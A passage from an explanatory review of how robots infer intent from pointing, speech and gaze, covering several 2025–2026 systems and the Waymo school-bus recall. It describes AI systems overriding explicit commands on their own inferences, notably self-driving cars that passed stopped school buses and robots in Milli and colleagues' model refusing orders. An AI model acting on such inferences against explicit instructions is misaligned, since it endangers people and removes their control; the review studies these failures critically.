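Pointing alone would make the vase the most likely target, with a probability of 57%. The words alone would make the honey and the jam equally likely, at 47% each. Together they make the honey the fairly clear favourite, but a robot that fetched the honey on this basis would still be wrong three times in ten.

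### What each part contributes

Lu and colleagues tested MIGU on 100 real scenes, each with a spoken instruction, a pointing gesture and a known target up to 3 m away. MIGU ranked the right target first in 83% of the scenes, compared with 51% when it used pointing alone and 46% when it used language and the image without pointing.

| Version | Right target ranked first | Right target in the top two |
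|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83% | 95% |
| Pointing alone | 51% | 76% |
| Language and image alone | 46% | 64% |
| *Simpler pointing models* | | |
| Distance from the pointing line | 76% | 89% |
| Equal likelihood within 20 cm of the line | 74% | 90% |
| Angle from the line, with a spread of 1 radian | 58% | 83% |
| *Other ways of finding candidates* | | |
| VLM picks from marked objects | 77% | 85% |
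| Separate detector draws the boxes | 60% | 76% |
| VLM refines its proposals over several rounds | 42% | 49% |
| VLM picks from a grid over the image | 40% | 45% |

Replacing the careful geometry with a simple measure of distance from the pointing line led the system to identify the right target in only seven fewer scenes out of 100, a difference that could partly be chance. But the simpler version assigned a much lower probability to the right target, which matters if the robot uses that probability to decide whether to act. The way the system found candidates could matter far more, since using a grid halved its accuracy. An engineer trying to make such a robot safer should probably check the VLM's list of candidates before refining the pointing model.

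Lu and colleagues chose scenes in which the words, the gesture or both were ambiguous, so the benchmark measures how much combining speech and gesture helps in hard cases, not how often a household would need it. They also ran a smaller test in which a wheeled humanoid attempted eight tasks three times each. It planned the task correctly in 20 of 24 attempts with both channels, compared with 10 using pointing alone and 11 using language alone. When it could also ask one yes-or-no question, it planned correctly in 22. The section on choosing whether to act, ask or wait explains its rule for asking.

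Places are harder to identify than objects because they have no outline. When someone says "put it here", a 13 cm error can send a glass over the edge of a table. In one of Lu and colleagues' demonstrations, a robot holding a cup had to work out where the person wanted it. The pointing model gave substantial probability to the floor and to places near a rubbish bin, but the VLM and the combined belief both favoured a table. The table was correct in this case, but someone who wanted the cup on the floor might have had trouble getting the robot to put it there.

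### How the belief can be confidently wrong

Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if they are independent evidence. MIGU assumes that, for a given intended point, the finger's direction doesn't depend on the words or on what else is in the scene. But people adjust their words and gestures to each other. Someone who says "the blue jar on the left" may wave an arm vaguely because the words are enough, whereas someone who says only "that" is likely to point more carefully. A model that uses the same spread for every gesture would give the vague wave too much weight.

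The calculation can also count the same evidence twice. If the person's arm is visible in the image, the VLM may already give a higher score to whatever the arm is pointing at. Suppose the gesture favours the honey over the jam by two to one, a probability of 67%. If the VLM's scores already reflect this, multiplying them by the pointing likelihood gives four to one, or 80%, although there is no new evidence.

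LEGS-POMDP, an object-search system, offers a way to reduce the double counting that could occur when speech and gesture carry the same evidence. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when the robot can't observe everything it needs to know. The system raises each channel's likelihood to a power, its weight, before multiplying, so a designer can reduce the influence of any channel. If two fully overlapping channels each favor an object by two to one, multiplying them unweighted gives four to one, while giving each a weight of ½ keeps the result at two to one. But someone has to choose the weights, and the right ones may differ between a careful speaker and a casual one. The LEGS-POMDP paper acknowledges that its model also treats the channels as independent, even though words like "that" tend to go together with pointing.

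A separate problem is that the VLM's scores aren't calibrated, so a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean that the VLM is right 80% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose not to calibrate them because this would take a huge dataset. They treat the scores only as relative preferences, but their formula uses them as if they were probabilities. Suppose the VLM mistakes the honey for shampoo and gives it 0.01, while giving the jam 0.99. With a spread of 13 cm, someone could point straight at the honey and the jam would still win unless it was more than 40 cm off the line. If the scores were 0.4 and 0.6, the jam would lose once it was more than 12 cm off. A simple precaution is to keep all scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which would reduce the 40 cm to 28.

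The most worrying case may be when the intended object is missing from the list. MIGU assumes that its model of the scene includes the target, and the last step makes the beliefs add up to one even when it doesn't. Suppose the VLM overlooks the honey in the three-object example and gives the vase a confidence of 0.01. The jam then receives a belief of 92%, even though it is 26 cm off the line and the person never meant it. A robot that asks for help only when two candidates have similar beliefs would not ask. Adding "none of these" as a candidate, with a small fixed score, would let the belief reflect a poor fit.

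### Leaving the interpretation to a model

Lu and colleagues compute the belief in a separate program. Two other teams convert the gesture into a form that a general-purpose model can use, then have the model work out what the person means.

GIVE, a system from Liu and colleagues, draws the hand's skeleton and a line from the index finger onto a VLA's camera image and adds a written description of the gesture. It helped a robot judge when to hand over an object as well as which one to pick up. The task was to pick up a peach, mango or carrot that a person pointed at, wait for them to hold out an open palm, and hand it over. The VLA completed none of 30 trials on its own and 24 with GIVE. With the drawing alone, the robot headed for the right object in 21 trials but responded to the open palm in only 7. Adding the description helped mostly with the open palm, raising these counts to 26 and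 24.

A separate test suggests why the line helps. Liu and colleagues showed a VLM images of a pointing hand and asked what the person was doing and which object they meant. Without the line, the VLM described the gesture correctly in 15 of 20 trials but named the right object in only 8. With the line, it named the right object in 18. The VLM could recognise pointing but was poor at following the finger across the image, so Liu and colleagues used only the term "target object" in the written description and relied on the line to show which object was meant.

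The line extends the finger, but Herbort and colleagues' experiment suggests that people don't aim along that line. Its length depends on a fixed multiplier that doesn't account for depth, and on a flat image it can cross several objects at different distances. The method also fails when the software can't find the hand, for example because the hand is moving quickly or something covers it. With two participants who were not in the training data, though, GIVE still headed for the right object in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 1 of 20 for the unaided VLA.

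*IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the interpretation to a model. The user wears a headset that records speech, gaze and the directions of any extended thumbs and index fingers. A language model (GPT-4o) receives the transcript, the objects near each of those directions and a description of the home. It writes nine possible instructions, ranked from most to least likely, and the user picks one.

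IntenBot accepts very loose gestures. It counts anything within 14° of the user's gaze or 11° of a finger as a possible target. At 3 m, that is a circle with a radius of about 75 cm or 58 cm. The team chose these ranges because they gave the highest accuracy in a study where 12 people instructed a virtual robot in a simulated home with 95 objects. In a pilot for the next study, the wide ranges included so many objects that accuracy fell, so the team told the model to prioritize objects within 2.8° of the gaze or 8° of a finger.

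The 95.4% accuracy reported in the first study counts a command as understood if the right instruction appeared anywhere among the nine. It also leaves out failures that the team corrected afterwards, mostly speech-recognition errors caused by the accents of people speaking English as a second language. Before those corrections, accuracy was 73.6%. The language model's misinterpretations caused only about 5% of the original errors, so the biggest weakness was in the words the model received.

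Twelve other people then tried the complete system in their native language. When they could mix speech, gaze and pointing freely, they were about as fast and accurate as with speech alone, used fewer words and found it less mentally demanding. But the model took about 15 seconds to produce its list, which is tolerable for a request to fetch a drink but too slow for a warning such as "mind the glass".

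The three designs leave different evidence for an overseer. MIGU can record every candidate with the VLM's confidence in it and its pointing likelihood, so an investigator can tell whether a wrong choice came from the pointing or the words. The record doesn't explain why the VLM gave a jar a score of 0.01. GIVE can save the image with the line drawn on it and the description of the gesture. If the line hit the right peach but the robot went for the carrot, the investigator knows that the VLA was at fault, but not how it used the line or whether the choice was close.

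IntenBot's list is the easiest to read because each option comes with a reason and the signals behind it. But the model generates that reason as text, and it may not describe how the model ranked the options. The user's selection is better evidence of what they meant, because it turns a glance and a mumbled "that" into an explicit command the user has seen in writing. This protection weakens if people get used to picking the first option without reading it, like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's operator who presses a button by reflex.

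### When a second channel is worth having

A camera that tracks hands and eyes adds cost and delay and records everything people do in front of it, so designers need to know when it improves on speech alone. Ghaleb, Wong and Kobrock (2026) provide specific evidence in *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue*. They used recordings of 45 pairs of Dutch speakers, in which one person described an unfamiliar object so the other could find it among 16. The objects had no names, and the speakers often showed shapes with their hands. They trained models to identify the object from the transcript, from the movement of the speaker's body and hands, or from both.

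The transcript alone gave the right object 46.5% of the time, and gesture alone about 20%, compared with 5.9% for guessing. The best combination reached 49.8%, but the gain was very uneven. In the quarter of cases where the transcript model was least certain, it was right only 20.3% of the time, and gesture added 7.5 percentage points. Gesture added 5.6 points in the next quarter and made no detectable difference in the two quarters where the transcript model was most certain.

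The gesture-only model scored about 20% in all four quarters, so the gestures in the uncertain cases were no more informative than the others. Gesture helped more where speech left more to resolve. The same pattern may explain why fusion did so much more for MIGU, since Lu and colleagues had picked scenes in which one channel was often insufficient. An earlier study led by Ghaleb, *I see what you mean* (2025), is also consistent with this. Its model identified only 24% of objects from the words spoken during a gesture, and did significantly better when it could also use the gesture.

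Adding gesture video helps only if the model can use it. Ghaleb and colleagues also gave video frames of the gestures to Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model. Even after they trained it for the task, it scored about 52.5% both with and without the frames. Adding a camera feed to such a model may reduce users' privacy without improving accuracy, so designers should check that accuracy falls when the gesture is removed.

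These results come from gestures that depict shapes, in a game with a fixed set of objects, so the exact gains won't carry over to pointing in a kitchen. But they do support consulting the second channel when the first leaves real doubt. For example, a robot could leave its hand-tracking off for "bring me the honey" when there is only one jar, and turn it on for "that one".

A robot that checks the gesture only when the words seem unclear will miss cases where the speech recogniser is confident but wrong and the person is pointing at something else. If an action could hurt someone, the gesture is worth checking even when the words seem clear, because it can reveal a mistake as well as resolve an ambiguity.

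### When speech and gesture disagree

A robot can do worse with conflicting speech and gesture than with no instruction. In simulated tests of LEGS-POMDP (He et al.), a robot searching rooms for an object found the right one 89% of the time when speech and gesture were both correct, 71% with speech alone, 62% with gesture alone and 48% with no instruction. Its success rate fell to 17% with a wrong gesture, 9% with wrong speech and 2.4% when the two conflicted.

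The robot also gave up its search sooner when the signals conflicted, after 59 steps on average, compared with 77 when they agreed and 162 with no instruction. A robot without instructions keeps looking and sometimes finds the object by itself. Conflicting signals seem to have made the robot settle quickly on the wrong thing rather than hesitate.

Multiplying speech and gesture scores can produce high confidence even when the two signals conflict. Suppose someone says "the blue cup" while pointing at a red bowl, and a bluish bowl stands somewhere between the cup and the red bowl. For fit with the words and then with the gesture, the cup scores 0.9 and 0.001, the red bowl 0.001 and 0.9, and the bluish bowl 0.1 and 0.1. The products are 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.01, so after normalisation the bluish bowl has a belief of 85%. It fits neither signal well, but each of the other objects has one score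 close to zero.

The compromise is sometimes right, because the person both described the colour and pointed badly, but the robot shouldn't be 85% sure of it. The sum of the products before normalisation is about 0.012 here, compared with 0.69 in the honey example. A sum this low is a warning that no candidate fits well, and dividing by it hides that warning. A designer can keep the sum, treat a very low value as a conflict, and log it along with the top candidate from each channel.

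The designer could also decide in advance which channel takes priority. Liu, Wang and colleagues tell their language model to give speech the highest priority and to give gaze and pointing equal priority below it. This makes sense when someone gives a full description while glancing around the room, but it is a poor rule when the recogniser mishears a word, which was by far the most common source of error in their first study. Their prompt handles one kind of conflict better. If the user says "that room" while pointing at several rooms, the model must list each room as a separate option and let the user choose.

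Some contradictions are only a matter of timing. Half the participants in that first study said they looked or pointed after speaking instead of while speaking. A robot that recorded the arm's direction at the word "that" could record it while the arm was still rising and pointing at the floor. Bolt's program, which read the arm at the word "there", had the same weakness. GIRAF uses the timing of each word to choose which video frames to examine. IntenBot avoids guessing, but the user has to wear a ring and press a button on it when their eyes and fingers are in position.

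AI agents that work on a computer do not have to allow for angular error, because an on-screen selection is exact, but they can still receive contradictory signals. A user may type "delete the old draft" while the new draft is selected. An agent that always followed the text would delete the wrong file if the user had mixed up the drafts' names, and one that always followed the selection would do so if the user had forgotten what they last clicked.

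## Inferring what a person wants from cues not meant as commands

Most of what a robot's camera records is not meant for the robot. Someone making toast might glance at the honey, reach halfway towards the shelf and turn back to the toaster. A flatmate who saw this might pass the honey. To do the same, a robot would have to estimate a goal the person hadn't stated, and allow for the possibility that the person wanted nothing from the robot.

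### The standard model

Intent inference usually starts from Bayes' rule, which the previous section applied to pointing. The probability of a goal *g* after the robot observes a cue *c* is proportional to the goal's prior probability times the probability that someone with that goal would produce the cue:

P(*g* | *c*) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*c* | *g*)

For pointing, geometry supplied the last factor. For everyday behaviour, it comes from the assumption that people tend to do what serves their goals, with some mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, call such a person "noisily rational" and use this formula:

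P(*c* | *g*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*c*, *g*) / β)

*Q* measures how well the behaviour serves the goal, and β sets how loosely behaviour follows goals. When β is close to zero, the person always does the best thing for their goal. When β is very large, they act at random. (Some researchers define β the other way up, so that a large value means careful behaviour.)

Suppose someone enters a kitchen with the table on one side and the sink on the other. A step towards their goal scores 0 and a step away scores −1. If both goals are equally likely at first and β is 1, one step towards the table raises the table's probability to 73%. The same step would raise it to 98% if β were 0.25, but only to 56% if β were 4. The robot can't observe β, which probably rises when the person is tired or on the phone.

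The prior matters just as much. If this person goes to the sink nine times out of ten, one step towards the table (with β at 1) raises the probability that they're going to the table from 10% to only 23%. Three steps in a row would raise it to 69%.

The formula treats every movement as a choice that serves a goal. This is reasonable for footsteps but less so for glances, because a person will look at a cat crossing the room regardless of their goal.

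### Updating the belief as cues arrive

A robot that receives several cues has to update its belief about what the person wants after each one. *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small helium blimp that a person sends to one of several destinations by pushing it or saying "left", "right", "straight" or "back". These are explicit commands by the intention test, but the software treats each one as partial evidence about the destination instead of an order to carry out. The same method could handle cues that nobody meant as commands.

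The software uses a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large set of guesses called particles. Each particle combines a destination **x**\* with a type of path towards it. The path follows the equation **ẋ** = *A*(**x** − **x**\*), where **x** is the blimp's position, **ẋ** is its velocity and the matrix *A* determines whether it flies straight or in a curve. The filter works as follows:

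1. Before any cue arrives, it spreads the particles across the listed destinations according to their prior probabilities.
2. When a cue arrives, it weights each particle by how well that particle predicts the cue. Once someone has pushed the blimp, it also varies the path shapes slightly at random before each weighting.
3. It sends the blimp towards the destination whose particles have the greatest total weight.
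4. It draws a new set of particles, copying those with high weights and dropping many of the others, but keeps a few for every destination.

For a push, the weight is exp(κₚ*c̄*), where *c̄* measures how closely the blimp's direction of movement over the next five seconds matched the direction the particle predicted. It is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The constant κₚ plays the same role as 1/β. If κₚ were 5, a destination straight ahead would get about 12 times the weight of one 60° to the side.

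For a spoken direction, the weight is κ_d raised to a power that ranges from almost 0 to 1, depending on how closely the destination matches the direction. A single spoken command can therefore change the odds between two destinations by a factor of at most κ_d, which helps the blimp recover from a misheard word. Keeping a few particles for every destination also helps, because otherwise one misleading cue could permanently eliminate the right destination.

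Five people each made 60 attempts to send the blimp to one of eight destinations. The blimp reached the right one within five interactions in 86 of 100 attempts with pushes and voice together, and in 63 of 100 with voice alone. Most of the successes with both channels took two interactions, typically a push to set the rough direction and a word to correct it. All five participants rated their confidence in the blimp's understanding at 4 or 5 out of 5, although it had failed in 14 of 100 attempts even with both channels.

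The blimp starts toward a destination after every cue, so the 86% includes attempts in which it first went the wrong way. Such mistakes are acceptable for a slow balloon that can bump into people harmlessly, but a robot carrying a hot pan should not act on its first guess to find out what a person wants.

In a simulation, Koley and colleagues gave the filter a bad prior, with 40% of the particles on the destination farthest from the right one. The filter needed 1.88 interactions on average, compared with 1.75 when all destinations started out equally likely. They conclude that the method is robust to a poor prior, because one informative cue largely overwrites it. This is an advantage when people mean every cue, but it would be a serious weakness with stray glances, because the prior should stop a robot from treating each glance as a sign of what the person wants.

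### What gaze adds to a request

Two systems from 2026 use eye-tracking glasses to record where a person looks and what they see. *EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) uses the glasses to complete vague requests such as "give me that driver". A vision-language model regularly reviews the last 120 frames of the wearer's view, with a marker showing their gaze and captions showing their speech. If it detects a request, it writes an instruction and picks the frame that most clearly shows what the person meant. A vision-language-action model then uses the instruction and the frame to carry out the request.

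Four people tested EDITH on three tasks. They pointed at three of six muffins for the robot to serve, pointed at tumblers and the baskets the robot should put them in, or glanced at the tools they needed while assembling a stand. EDITH completed every step in 48.6% of trials. Versions that received only the spoken words and the robot's own camera images averaged below 7%, as expected, since the words alone never identified the target.

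Lee and colleagues also gave a language-only robot complete descriptions, such as the flavour of each muffin, and it succeeded in 38.9% of trials. That robot used a single model instead of EDITH's separate planner and controller, so the glasses may not explain the whole difference in success. In these comparisons, they never removed gaze while keeping the wearer's view, so much of the benefit could come from the camera position. Pointing is easier to read from the wearer's viewpoint, and success on the muffin task fell by 41.7 percentage points when they replaced that view with the robot's.

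*HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset, released in November, with 38.56 hours of recordings of 17 people making 1,836 spoken requests to a mobile two-armed robot. A hidden or remote operator moved the robot around a staged home. The researchers gave a general-purpose vision-language model different parts of the recordings and had it work out each request.

| What the model received | Object's location correct | Sequence of steps correct |
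|---|---|---|
| Words only | 20.5% | 30.3% |
| Words and robot's cameras | 54.9% | 63.5% |
| The same, plus the wearer's view | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| The same, assuming the wearer looks at the centre | 71.4% | 75.1% |
| The same, with measured gaze instead | 77.7% | 78.1% |

The wearer's view raised location accuracy by 16 points, and measured gaze added about 6 more. Assuming that people look at the centre of their view hardly helped, so eye tracking provided information that head direction did not. The evidence that gaze improves the sequence of steps is weaker. Measured gaze beat the centre assumption by 3 points, but a repeat run with the same inputs scored almost 2 points lower than the one in the table.

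When Zhang and colleagues combined their best models on a real robot, it completed 5 of 27 requests, or 18.5%. In separate tests, the robot completed 81% of its journeys and 68% of pick-and-place attempts. At those rates, a request that needed two of each would succeed about 31% of the time even if the robot understood it perfectly. Many of the failures therefore probably came from movement, so the 18.5% is a poor measure of how often the system misread what people wanted.

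EDITH's misreadings are easier to isolate because Lee and colleagues also tested a version in which a human chose the instructions and frames. On average, the VLM's errors caused more failures than the VLA's. Most of the VLM's errors came from choosing a frame slightly before or after the right moment, especially when people made requests in quick succession.

Timing also explains why a simpler existing method did worse than EDITH. The simpler method picks the object the person's eyes settle on while they say "this". But people asking for several muffins often looked at the next one before they had finished naming the previous one. When they also kept checking a phone, the simpler method's success rate fell from 22.9% to 12.5%, while EDITH's did not fall.

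EDITH can queue several tasks, but in the published procedure a task leaves the queue only when the VLA estimates that it is complete. If the VLM mistakes a glance for a request, the procedure specifies no way for the person to cancel the resulting task. A designer should add a way to cancel tasks and show the person the queue.

### Most glances are not requests

The people testing EDITH and HEIR were there to ask a robot for things. At home, most glances would have nothing to do with the robot, which creates the same problem as overheard speech. Suppose a person glances at things 1,000 times an hour, and 10 of those glances signal a wish. A detector that catches 95% of the wishes and wrongly responds to 2% of the other glances will respond to 9.5 wishes and 19.8 other glances an hour. Only about a third of its responses would be wanted, and an unwanted one would come roughly every three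 minutes.

For nine in ten of its detections to be correct while it still catches 95% of the wishes, the detector could mistake only about 0.1% of the other glances for wishes. That limit is nearly twenty times stricter, and laboratory tests may not show that it is needed. If a developer tests the detector on equal numbers of wishes and ordinary glances, 98% of its detections will be correct. A robot that used this 98% as its confidence in a kitchen would be far too confident, because only 32% of its detections there would be correct.

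Designers of gaze interfaces call a related difficulty the *Midas touch* problem, after the king whose touch turned everything to gold, including his food. People also use their eyes to see, so an interface that treats a look as a command can act when they only meant to look. For example, if looking at a lamp turns it on, a person can't look to check whether it is on without switching it on.

A common remedy is *dwell time*, where the system responds only after the person has looked at something for a set period. If ordinary looks lasted 0.4 seconds on average and longer ones became exponentially rarer, about 81 of the 990 glances in the example would last more than one second, but only about 7 would last more than two. Dwell time filters real looks less well, because people stare at a label to read it or at nothing while they think. A long dwell time is also tiring, and far too slow for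 a warning.

A dwell-time threshold can also turn gaze into an explicit command, because someone who knows that a two-second stare selects an object can stare on purpose. This makes the robot's actions easier to account for, but a visitor who doesn't know the rule can still give a command by accident.

The other main remedy is to require confirmation from a second channel, such as a button or a word. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (Rüppel, Rudenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which glasses track the wearer's gaze continuously, but the software passes the gaze data to a language model only after detecting speech. The wearer can therefore look around in silence without triggering anything.

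If a confirming cue accompanied 80% of the real wishes in the example but only 5% of the false alarms, the robot would respond to 7.6 wishes and one false alarm an hour. It would be right 88% of the time, but it would miss almost two more wishes an hour. This assumes that the two cues are independent, which may not hold. Someone reading a recipe aloud, for example, may look at the flour and say "flour" without wanting the robot to do anything.

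Speech and gaze also have to be matched in time. Rüppel and colleagues' software waits three seconds after the last word in case the speaker has only paused, then uses the visual information from when the transcription is finished. By then the person may be looking at something else. A safer design would store the gaze from before and during the sentence, since the muffin task showed that people can look at something before they mention it.

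### When inference may override an instruction

Most inferences about what people want fill gaps in their requests without contradicting them. For example, if someone asks for tea, a robot may infer from past mornings that they take milk. The harder case is when someone asks for one thing and the robot judges that they more likely want another.

Milli and colleagues modeled this case mathematically. A person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot decides whether to do it. Each action has several features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. Only the person knows the weights, but the person is noisily rational and so sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot treats each order as evidence about the weights.

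They compare this robot with one that always obeys. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage* as the extra value the robot expects to gain over following every order. They prove that this advantage is never negative for a robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights, because the robot can always follow the order and departs from it only when it expects to do better. They also prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

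In the simulations, with 10 actions and 10 features, the robot's advantage grew and its obedience fell as it learned. Eventually it followed orders only when they called for the best action. When the person made more errors, the robot's eventual advantage was larger, but it took longer to learn.

The main reason to be careful with these results is that they assume the robot's model of the person is right. The model also treats the person's preferences as fixed. Suppose a robot starts with equal odds that its owner prefers decaf or regular coffee, and assumes that each order matches the preference 90% of the time. After 19 orders for decaf, the owner asks for regular because a doctor has said that it is fine. The odds still favour decaf by 9¹⁸ to one, so the robot makes decaf. The owner would have to ask for regular 19 times in a row before the odds were even.

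A robot can also refuse a sensible order because its model can't represent the preference behind it. Suppose the robot scores stove settings only by their heat, so that more heat is either always better or always worse. Medium is then never the single best setting, and the robot may never choose it, however often someone asks. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot acting on estimated preferences can follow an order only if some preference in its model would make the ordered action the best one.

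One study found that a robot whose model lacks a feature the person cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot obey more, but it still does better than one that always obeys. A designer who is unsure which features matter to the person should therefore include more of them.

How a robot estimates preferences also affects whether it obeys. A *maximum-likelihood* estimate picks the preferences that best explain the orders and ignores the prior. If the size of the preference weights is limited, a robot using this estimate follows its first order whenever some possible preferences would justify it. The theoretically optimal robot may not, because its prior can outweigh the order. The maximum-likelihood robot also takes the same actions even if its designer gets β wrong. Milli and colleagues conclude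 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now their approximations should err on the side of obedience.

A designer can also limit what the inference may do. Someone might put a pan on the right burner and say "turn on the left one". The robot has good evidence of a slip, but if it lights the right burner and is wrong, it has lit a flame nobody asked for. It could instead treat the inference as a reason to wait. Waiting is still disobedience, but it leaves the choice with the person. Obeying an order to stop should not depend on this kind of inference, though *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), discussed in a later section, examines when a robot would have an incentive to let a person switch it off.

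The same rule suits AI agents without bodies. If a user tells an agent to send a client an invoice for £5,000 and every earlier invoice was for £500, the agent may be right to suspect a typing error. It should point out the discrepancy before sending the invoice. If it silently corrected the amount, the client would receive an invoice that didn't match the user's instruction.

### Mistaking behaviour for a message

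Robots can also go wrong by assuming that people are trying to tell them something. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a *literal* person, who only pursues a goal, from a *pedagogic* one, who chooses actions to teach the robot that goal. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is dealing with.

In one example, a robot watches someone walk to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is not, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot initially gives a 50% probability to the grass being off limits, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, that probability rises to 67%. If it assumes the person is pedagogic,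 it becomes certain, because a pedagogic person would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. That certainty is unfounded if the person was just walking to work.

Milli and Dragan prove that this is the worst pairing. Write *H*₀ and *H*₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, *R*₀ and *R*₁ for the matching robots, and *U* for the payoff they share. Then:

*U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁)

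The proof takes one step for each inequality. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so no other robot does better with them. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because they adapted their behaviour to it. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with a literal person.

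They then tested the robots on data from 60 people who moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a points penalty. Some people only collected points, while others knew that a learner would see their route. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

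Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they try to teach a robot through their actions, and that this variation hurts a robot that assumes it is being taught more than one that interprets actions literally. Having the robot estimate how much each person was teaching did not help. Milli and Dragan also show that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about their goals.

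Implicit cues are literal behaviour in this sense, because people don't produce them to inform the robot. A robot that treats a glance as a message is therefore in the worst of the four pairings. It may also read meaning into what the person didn't do, for example by concluding that someone who never looked at the jam doesn't want any. These results come from simple grids, but they support treating glances and postures as weak evidence of what the person wants, unless the person has shown that they are addressing the robot.

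### Noticing that no explanation fits

Someone wandering around a kitchen in search of a lost phone may pass the table and the sink several times. A robot that considers only those two as possible goals will become more confident that the person wants one of them. The same happens when the person wants an object that isn't on the robot's list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that even methods that track uncertainty have this fault. They studied people who correct a robot by pushing its arm while it works, a setting in which the robot can learn something the person did not intend to teach.

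One way to detect the problem is to estimate β from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose the person looking for the phone takes six steps towards the table and four towards the sink. With β fixed at 1, as in the earlier example, the probability the robot assigns to the table rises to 88%. But someone heading for the table with a β of 1 would take about 73% of their steps towards it, and this person took only 60%. The best-fitting β is about 2.5, which lowers the probability to 69%. If the steps had been split evenly, the best estimate would have been that the person was moving at random with respect to both goals.

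The robot can't tell from a high estimate of β whether the person is acting aimlessly or has a goal that isn't on the robot's list, but in either case it should rely less on what it has inferred. Estimating β takes several observations, so it would not protect against a single misleading glance.

Milli and colleagues propose a different check, based on a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of a person's preferences. This robot should nearly always follow the person's first order, so a refusal suggests that its model lacks something the person cares about, and it can fall back on obedience. A glance contains no order to obey, so the equivalent fallback is to do nothing.

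These checks become less sensitive as the list of hypotheses grows. If eight destinations surrounded the blimp at equal angles, any push would point within 22.5° of one of them, so even someone shoving the blimp out of their face would seem to be choosing a destination. Koley and colleagues' filter calculates how well its best guess explains a push, but a poor fit only makes it try more path shapes, and it still sends the blimp to a listed destination. A richer model may make a robot more obedient, as Milli and colleagues found, but it also makes it easier to find an intention that fits an accidental movement.

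### The school-bus recall

Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall, mentioned earlier as a case of a machine's goal overriding a command, also shows what can happen when an inference outweighs an explicit signal, here the flashing red lights and extended stop arm of a US school bus.

The recall report on NHTSA's website attributes the cars' early departures to a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it might be in the bus's way and, in the report's words, "reasoned that it should proceed".

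The bus driver had given an explicit command to stop, but the software gave more weight to an estimate of what the bus, or another priority vehicle, was about to do. That estimate may have been sensible in ordinary traffic, where a stopped bus is often about to pull out. But a bus with its stop arm extended is holding traffic back for children, so the signal should have overridden the estimate.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the school bus. Its engineers found the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying put for an active school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

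This was a sensible repair because it did not require perfect predictions. The case also shows that changing one part of a system can make an old feature dangerous. Testing the new prediction method alone might have shown an improvement. To find the danger, Waymo would have had to test it together with every rule that used the predictions.

Ranking the stop signal first only helps if the car recognises it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a failure in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, about two months after the update. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.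 Five other vehicles, apparently all driven by humans, also passed the bus.

The car used a second channel by asking a worker whether the bus's signals were active, but the worker wrongly answered "No." The worker was answering a factual question, not ordering the car to drive, so the software could have treated the answer as evidence. If the software had estimated a 50% chance that the signals were active, and such workers were right 95% of the time, a "No" would have lowered that chance to 5%. That is still too high if passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting. The car could have stayed where it was and asked someone else.

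NHTSA is now examining whether the update worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools had recorded another six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

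NHTSA has not yet determined why the incidents continued. The cars may still have acted on the original inference in some situations, or the later incidents may have had other causes. The January case points to another cause, since the car drove on after a wrong answer about the signals, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests the car had concluded that it was in the way. If so, the update could have fixed the fault described in the recall report without making the cars safe around school buses.

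Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, especially because the Austin bus had cameras that record passing vehicles. But a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it, so the count could miss cars that moved off too early where nobody was checking.

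## Choosing whether to act, ask or wait

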